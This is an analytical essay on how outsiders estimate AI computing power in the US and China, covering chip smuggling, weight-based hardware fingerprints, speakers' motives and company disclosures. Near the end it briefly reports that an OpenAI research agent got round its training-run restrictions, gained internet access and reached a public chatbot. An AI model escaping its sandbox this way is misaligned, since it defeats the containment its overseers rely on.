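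Huang may have believed what he said, but his remarks mattered regardless because Nvidia was seeking export licences at the time. Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, suggested in a letter that his remarks had influenced officials who granted the licences (Senator Jim Banks's office, 2026).

Huang has said that Nvidia's Chinese competitors have become "giants" and that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls (AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026)). In April 2026 he put Nvidia's share at zero, which was about right for lawful sales but left out smuggled chips. "Giants" is a fair description of Huawei inside China, though Epoch AI expects Huawei's output this year to equal less than 4% of the computing power that Nvidia ships worldwide.

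Some people would profit from a high figure. Culper Research, a short-seller (an investor that makes money when a share price falls), alleged in May that China accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in its 2026 financial year. Warren's letter cites this figure. The figure combines smuggling with sales through Southeast Asian intermediaries, some of which may have been lawful, so even if it is correct, it isn't an estimate of smuggling alone.

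### American laboratories and officials

American developers spend far more on computing than Chinese ones do. When a Chinese model comes close to theirs, chip smuggling and copying are less embarrassing explanations for them than better engineering. Both explanations also support restrictions on their Chinese competitors.

The copying charge refers to distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI and Anthropic accused DeepSeek of it before a US official repeated the charge in February, according to Reuters. In July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. He also said Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, a type of Blackwell chip, and had used others in Thailand, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

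The timing limits how much Fable could have contributed to K3. Anthropic had to disable Fable 5 worldwide in mid-June, days after its launch, and K3 came out about five weeks later. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in post-training, but pre-training a model of K3's size probably took two months or more.

The models themselves provide better evidence about the chips, because a weights file can contain traces of the hardware. Before training starts, software fills the model with random-looking numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The chip splits this job among its processor cores, so chips with different numbers of cores arrange the numbers differently. Training changes the weights but doesn't always erase the original pattern.

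*Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published by Unemployment Labs in November, describes a search through about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for the ones that best match each model. DeepSeek-V3 matched Hopper, V4-Flash matched the B200 or B300 (148 cores), and V4-Pro and Kimi K3 matched the GB200 or GB300 (152 cores).

A search that large will produce some strong matches by luck. Sigma measures how far a result stands out from random variation, and the best lucky matches should reach about 8 sigma. The main matches for the six Blackwell models were between 49 and 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

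Owen (2026) notes in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* that Unemployment Labs is a non-profit led by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher. Their background matters less than it would for an anonymous tip, because anyone can download the same weights and repeat the search.

So Kratsios was probably right about the type of chip. The test can't show whether the chips were in Thailand, or whether Moonshot bought or rented them. Buying GB300s would have broken the export rules, while renting them abroad was generally still legal in July.

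The result also only weakly supports high smuggling estimates. Unemployment Labs calculates that five of the Blackwell models needed about 6,600 to 9,250 chips in total. At 2.5 H100e each, that is at most about 23,000 H100e, or less than 4% of what Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved by the end of 2025.

Officials can have a reason to give low figures too. The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 Huawei chips for 2025, a quarter of the highest estimates, suggested that the export controls were working.

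### The export-control debate and its researchers

Both sides of this debate can use the same claim. After it was claimed that DeepSeek had trained on Blackwells, two former Biden White House officials told Reuters what they thought it showed: for Chris McGuire, the danger of exporting any AI chips to China, and for Saif Khan, how short of chips China was and so how much H200 sales would help it. An opponent of the controls could answer that DeepSeek got the chips anyway. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, and Huang argued that selling chips to China makes Huawei less determined to catch up.

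A low estimate of Huawei's output suits people who want to keep the export controls, because it implies that China can't easily replace the chips it is denied. A high estimate suits people who want to sell chips to China. People can use a high estimate of smuggling to argue either for more inspectors or for abandoning the controls.

The researchers have views as well:

- Grunewald and Fist, who wrote the CNAS smuggling study, want more money for enforcement and location checks on chips. Fist also worked at IFP, which produced the H200 analysis.
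- McGuire wrote the Council on Foreign Relations' scenarios for Huawei. His middle one for 2025 is half of Epoch AI's estimate.
- ChinaTalk wants cloud companies to identify their customers.
- SemiAnalysis sells its data, so it gains from a reputation for knowing things that others don't.
- The research firm Rhodium Group wants the US and its allies to build a "trusted tech coalition" against Chinese suppliers. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues accept Chinese laboratories' complaints of a chip shortage, which fit Rhodium's view that the controls are holding China back.

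Open Philanthropy, an American foundation now called Coefficient Giving, has funded Epoch AI, CNAS and IFP. Having the same funder might encourage a shared outlook, but a simpler explanation for the groups' similar numbers is that they use one another's data.

The CNAS study argues hardest for enforcement, but its smuggling figure for 2024 is the lowest of the three. If these positions were driving the estimates, you would expect it to be the highest.

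### A motive is not evidence of a lie

Nearly everyone who knows how many chips a company has also has a stake in the figure. Rejecting every claim made by people with a stake in it would leave hardly any evidence.

What a motive does is make a statement less informative. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a claim is true. If the speaker would always make it when it was true, but only half the time when it was false, hearing it should raise your estimate to 67%:

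0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25) ≈ 67%

If a speaker would make a claim whether or not it was true, a reader who thought it 50% likely to be true has no reason to raise or lower that estimate. A convenient claim can still be true, as Huawei's sales claim probably is.

In January 2025, Patel and colleagues read too much into DeepSeek's possible motive for not saying how much computing it had used. The paper on its R1 model gave no figure, and they concluded that the true number would have revealed a bigger fleet than DeepSeek admitted to having. Eight months later DeepSeek published a figure of 147,000 GPU-hours, which its 2,048 H800s could have supplied in three days. The figure is DeepSeek's own and leaves out failed experiments, but if it is even roughly right, publishing it in January would not have revealed a bigger fleet.

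It is also normal for developers not to disclose their hardware. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no public indication of which chips trained more than 40% of the 4,000 most downloaded models on the company's site.

### Are DeepSeek-V3's GPU-hours true?

The sharpest arguments about motives have been over V3's reported hours. ChinaTalk multiplies them by 1.5 because it thinks Chinese labs want to look efficient and play down their need for chips.

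The best reason to believe DeepSeek's reported GPU hours is that it didn't have to publish them. It would have lost almost nothing by leaving them out, and a false number could have damaged its reputation with the researchers it wants to hire and impress. DeepSeek also released the weights and described its methods in detail, so competitors could test whether the methods saved as much computing as it said. The hours fit the model's size and the amount of training data, and they imply about the same efficiency as Meta's training.

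The Nvidia records that a congressional committee obtained also help, because Nvidia didn't write them for the public. In them, according to Bloomberg, Nvidia credits R1's performance to "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware" for the H800.

There are good reasons to doubt DeepSeek's total, but none of them shows that it is false. DeepSeek seems to have calculated it from a rounded rate, and twice as many hours could have produced the same model. The Hopper fingerprint doesn't rule out banned chips either, because the H800 and H100 look identical in the test. Unemployment Labs estimates that V3 needed 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. But that estimate assumes 35% utilisation, the same rate that DeepSeek's reported hours imply, so the two figures were almost certain to match.

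DeepSeek's behaviour with V4 could support either side. It apparently used Blackwells and published no GPU-hours, so it leaves out awkward facts. But that suggests it says nothing when it has something to hide, which makes the GPU-hours it published for V3 more believable. Those hours are probably about right, and the only evidence for ChinaTalk's extra 50% is DeepSeek's motive to understate them.

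### Testing two claims from 2026

Four questions help in judging claims like these. Does the claim hurt the person making it? Can outsiders check it against physical evidence? Could the speaker face legal penalties if it is false, as a company's directors can over a share prospectus? Would a named person lose credibility if it proved wrong?

The American claim, made in February, is that DeepSeek had trained its new model on Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia. The Chinese claim is that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2, released in June, entirely on Huawei chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* repeats the Chinese claim with the word "purportedly".

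| Test | DeepSeek used Blackwells | GLM-5.2 used only Huawei chips |
|---|---|---|
| Against the speaker's interest? | Partly, because it revealed that the controls had leaked | No, because independence from Nvidia appeals to Beijing and investors |
| Physical check? | Yes for the chips, no for their location | Partly, through the weights |
| Legal penalties? | Unlikely | Unlikely for a press report, possible for a stock-exchange filing |
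| Named source? | No | None given |

The American claim looked weak in February because the official who made it was anonymous and offered no evidence. The weights test later found Blackwell traces in both versions of V4. For V4-Flash, Unemployment Labs reproduced the match on a physical Blackwell chip and ruled out the only known alternative, a specially configured AMD chip that is also restricted.

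DeepSeek therefore very likely used Blackwells to create V4's starting weights, and probably trained the model on them. There is still no proof that the chips were in Inner Mongolia or that they were smuggled. DeepSeek could have used chips in another country. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials worried in June that Chinese companies had acquired Blackwells through overseas subsidiaries.

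The evidence for the Chinese claim is weaker. "Trained on Huawei chips" is easy to confuse with "runs on Huawei chips", and SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.1* says only that Z.ai reports "support" for GLM-5 on chips from Huawei and six other Chinese makers. Z.ai does say that it trained a smaller product, the image generator GLM-Image, entirely on Chinese chips, a claim that Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) found in one of the company's job advertisements. But Epoch AI's best guess is that Chinese laboratories rarely use domestic chips to pre-train large models.

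The weights also support this. Unemployment Labs found that the newest GLM model it could read matched Nvidia's Hopper chips, but it doesn't name the version in its main findings. If it was GLM-5.2, or an earlier model that Z.ai built GLM-5.2 from, then GLM-5.2 was almost certainly not trained entirely on Huawei chips. Z.ai could still have used Huawei chips for some of the later training, since the test shows only which kind of chip the weights began on. Nor would a match mean that Z.ai had smuggled chips, because it could have legally bought H800s, a Hopper model, until October 2023.

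## What China can see of US development

OpenAI doesn't release the weights of its main models, so nobody outside the company can run the weights test on GPT-6.2. An analyst in Beijing has very little evidence of how much computing went into the model. But the same analyst could use public figures to estimate how many chips OpenAI has, probably in an afternoon.

### Building sites and permits

A lot of information about American data centres is public because their owners announce them to investors, apply for permits and argue with local residents. Epoch AI collects much of it in an open database. The database covered 13 sites, all in the United States, when its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced it. Together these sites had about 2.5 million H100e, more than ChinaTalk later estimated for all the chips inside China.

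Colossus 2 is an example of how outsiders can combine sources. According to TechSpot, researchers found that its owner had put gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get permits faster. Satellite images showed that the turbines were connected. Elon Musk had also said publicly that 110,000 GB200 chips were running, which is equivalent to 275,000 H100e at 2.5 H100e per chip.

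These sources are good enough for forecasts. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.4 million H100e in 2026, and its estimate for the end of November 2026 was 1.475 million, though this is not an independent check because both figures are Epoch AI's. Its forecast of timing was less accurate. It expected five American sites to pass one gigawatt by July, counting cooling and other overheads, though it called one of them borderline. The fifth-largest site in its database has 636 megawatts of IT power, or about 830 with typical overheads, so at least one of the five is late.

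Epoch AI has also missed some American sites. TechSpot reports that sites too obscure for Epoch AI to find held about 15% of the world's AI compute in November 2025. That looks like a mistake, because Epoch AI gave 15% as the share held by the 13 sites it had found, and the share it had missed was much larger.

A bigger problem for anyone studying a particular laboratory is that a building's owner is often not its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, and permits don't normally name a company that rents from the building's tenant.

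### OpenAI's chips, worked out from its electricity

OpenAI has made its computing power easier to estimate by publishing the power capacity of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. It is the only leading laboratory to have done so, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

To turn that into chips, the analyst needs to know how much power one H100e takes. Colossus 1, an older site in Memphis, offers a rough guide. It has 300 megawatts of capacity and about 300,000 H100e, or one kilowatt each. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts is 1.9 million kilowatts, so:

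1.9 million kW ÷ 1 kW ≈ 1.9 million H100e

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) does this more carefully, using Nvidia's chip specifications and an assumed mix of chip generations. It gets about 1.7 million, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

The mix of chips matters because newer chips deliver more computing power per kilowatt. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI needed about 1.6 kilowatts per H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.1 a year later. An analyst who applied the old ratio to the new capacity would get 1.2 million H100e, 30% too low.

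Spending provides a check. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. At $2 per GPU-hour:

$16 billion ÷ $2 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 913,000 H100e, on average over the year

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from 386,000 H100e to 1.74 million during 2025, which averages about 900,000 if it grew at a steady percentage rate. The close match is partly luck, since assuming a price of $1.50 would give 1.2 million and $3 would give 600,000. But the two methods would have disagreed badly if the power figure had been wrong by a factor of three.

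Neither method covers the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks these chips might add 25% to OpenAI's total, and at most 50%.

### Google DeepMind is much harder

The other big American laboratories have published less, and the intervals are wider:

| Laboratory | H100e, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
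| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that Google owned roughly 5 million H100e at the end of 2025. DeepMind's share could be as low as 1 million or as high as 2.5 million, even though Google is one of the most closely watched companies in the world. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but that half includes business customers' use of DeepMind's own Gemini models. The other half is split between DeepMind and other uses, such as recommendation systems. Satellite images can't show this split, because the same building may serve all of these uses.

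The estimate for SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips were in two well-studied buildings. Anthropic's estimate rests partly on an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had no obvious reason to overstate Anthropic's capacity, but it may not have known the true figure.

### What Anthropic's share filing adds

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, ahead of a share sale. It should be the best document yet on an American laboratory's computing.

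Most of what it reveals is about money. Compute cost Anthropic $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, as Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports. At $2 per hour, over the quarter's 2,184 hours, that pays for:

$5.6 billion ÷ $2 ÷ 2,184 ≈ 1.28 million H100e

At $1.50 the estimate is 1.7 million, and at $3 it is 850,000. That range is almost identical to Epoch AI's interval for the previous December, so the filing hardly narrows the estimate unless the analyst also knows what Anthropic pays.

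That price can vary widely. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a page for investors, SpaceX disclosed in a filing that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Those chips amount to 300,000 H100e, so the price works out at about $5.70 per H100e-hour, nearly three times the $2 used above. Epoch AI says the deal also includes part of Colossus 2, so the real price per chip is lower. But an analyst who knew only the $15 billion annual payment and assumed $2 an hour would have estimated some 860,000 H100e, far more than Colossus 1 has.

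The totals for Anthropic's future commitments are even harder to use. Forlini gives $542 billion to $567 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts them at roughly $800 billion, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) takes the figure in its title from an amendment of 10 November. Part of the difference comes from newer contracts. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, explains that the filing also has several overlapping measures of purchases and leases, which can't simply be added. Some of the contracts run for 20 years and cover power as well as chips, so dividing $900 billion by the price of a Blackwell wouldn't give the number of chips ordered.

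The prospectus is more helpful on the types of chips. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and chips from Nvidia and AMD, so an estimate that assumed only Nvidia hardware would get the mix wrong.

OpenAI may be next. It has filed confidentially and is looking at a listing in 2027, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### The training runs are mostly hidden

DeepSeek published V3's active parameter count, number of training tokens and GPU-hours, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish none of these figures for their main models. Epoch AI says that since early 2025 it has had little data on the training compute of leading closed models.

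Knowing the size of the fleet gives only a ceiling. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. Suppose it had put the whole research half, about 870,000 H100e, into a single run for 90 days at 35% MFU:

870,000 × 989 trillion × 35% × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP

The same chips could have repeated Kimi K3's estimated pre-training in about 20 hours. But OpenAI almost certainly didn't use them this way, since most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final runs. The real figure could be a tenth or a hundredth of the maximum.

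There are exceptions. Meta published the token count and GPU-hours for Llama 3.1. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss-120b, which it released for download in 2025, lists 2.1 million H100-hours of training. At 35% MFU, that is about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3. But gpt-oss-120b is a small, free model, and its training compute is a poor guide to that of the models OpenAI sells.

In November OpenAI published its internal measurements of perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but thought agreeing on shared safety measures was more urgent.

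Chinese laboratories can also read the perplexity scores that OpenAI shares. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the scores barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved a lot by GPT-6.2, and that an unreleased model scores better still. Chinese laboratories therefore now know that OpenAI's pre-training is advancing again and that the company has a stronger model it has not released.

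A Chinese developer can't work out a US model's training FLOP from its scores, because a better score can come from more computing, better data or a better method. It also can't easily compare its own models with the US model, because the score depends on the test text and on how each model splits text into tokens.

### When outsiders hear about unreleased models

Observers in China usually learn about events inside a US AI company when the company decides to disclose them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. The basic facts were public by 27 September, when IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that an agent in a training run had got round the restrictions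 and reached a public chatbot.

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* mentioned that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. Outsiders learned about the run because OpenAI had postponed it. If it had gone ahead on schedule, they might have heard nothing until a product came out.

A company has less control over what becomes public when an incident affects others. After a July incident involving the systems of another company, Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) said that one of the models involved was an internal research prototype it had never meant to release.

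None of this helps much in estimating compute. An analyst can learn that a model exists and that it misbehaved without learning any of the inputs to either formula.

A few outsiders now see more than the public does. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, whose staff examine OpenAI's models on site in a secure environment. OpenAI's rules cover what they can publish and when, so readers in China, like those elsewhere, see only what is published.

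### What disclosure laws require

Recent laws have done little to change this. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record how much computing they used for training, but they give that record to regulators on request, not to the public. They must publish a summary of their training data, but on the official template they report the amount of text only in broad bands. DeepSeek-V3, LongCat 2.0 and probably every leading American model would fall in the highest band, which covers anything above 10 trillion tokens.

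California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and a report with each new model. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but doesn't require developers to publish how much compute they used.

The thresholds themselves give analysts a little information. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets those duties, so OpenAI presumably has at least one model above the threshold. An analyst can place a large OpenAI run somewhere between 10^25 FLOP and the ceiling of 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

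### Court cases

Trials sometimes reveal figures that a company hadn't planned to publish. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times the 2025 figure. That helps outsiders forecast how many chips OpenAI will have, though the price per chip is, as usual, uncertain.

Theft is the other way such information gets out, and the clearest case involves Google. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. According to the Justice Department, Ding copied confidential files to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. The files covered Google's TPU chips, its systems built from graphics chips, and the software that lets thousands of chips work together as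 one supercomputer.

Files like these could help an engineer build a better cluster. They would be much less help in counting Google's chips, and a count from 2023 would be badly out of date. The verdict also doesn't show that the Chinese government received anything. The espionage law requires prosecutors to prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that any files were delivered.

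### Chinese estimates of American computing power

Chinese officials have access to all the public material above, but they publicise the comparison as a ranking. The National Data Administration puts China second in the world in AI computing power. That is almost certainly right, but it doesn't show how far China is behind the United States.

In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference that American computing power might be 10 to 100 times China's. That looks too high for the two countries as a whole. The estimates based on ChinaTalk's count range from three to nine times, and Epoch AI's trade data imply about seven.

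But it describes individual laboratories well. If DeepSeek had about 20,000 H100 equivalents in May 2026, OpenAI had 87 times as many five months earlier.

The one-twentieth figure in Liang's leaked transcript would greatly overstate DeepSeek's relative size if it compared fleets. Even SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five American laboratories in the table, had 31 times DeepSeek's reported total. The figure could be right for individual training runs, but Liang, like everyone else, would have had to guess how much computing power the American runs used.

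Chinese analysts also use American numbers. The brokerage report on Zhipu, for example, used SemiAnalysis's rental prices. A Chinese estimate that agrees with an American one may therefore not be independent of it.

### Does each side see what the other can't?

A neat way to describe all this is that outsiders see China's models well and its data centres poorly, while for the United States it is the other way round. The figures support the part about models much more strongly than the part about data centres:

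| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory's chips | OpenAI: 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e | DeepSeek, early 2025: about 10,000 to 28,000 H100e |
| One laboratory's training run | OpenAI: about 10^25 to 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP | Kimi K3: 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP |

Estimates for the American training runs span a factor of 230, compared with a factor of three for Kimi K3, one of the less well-documented Chinese models. DeepSeek published enough about V4-Pro for outsiders to calculate that its pre-training took close to 10^25 floating-point operations.

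For chips, the top of the estimated range is 1.7 times the bottom for OpenAI and 2.8 times for DeepSeek. The difference between the two companies is much smaller here, and the estimate for Google DeepMind, at 2.5 times, is nearly as uncertain as the one for DeepSeek. The comparison is rough because the American ranges are statistical intervals, while DeepSeek's is the gap between two accounts that could both be wrong. The contrast is sharper for buildings, though outsiders can study a Chinese site in detail if they know where to look, as they did at Horinger.

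The claim that outsiders can see Chinese models well also needs some qualification, because K3 has no published token count and V4 has no published GPU-hours. If Chinese developers keep disclosing less, outsiders will still have the weights but will have to guess the size of the training run.
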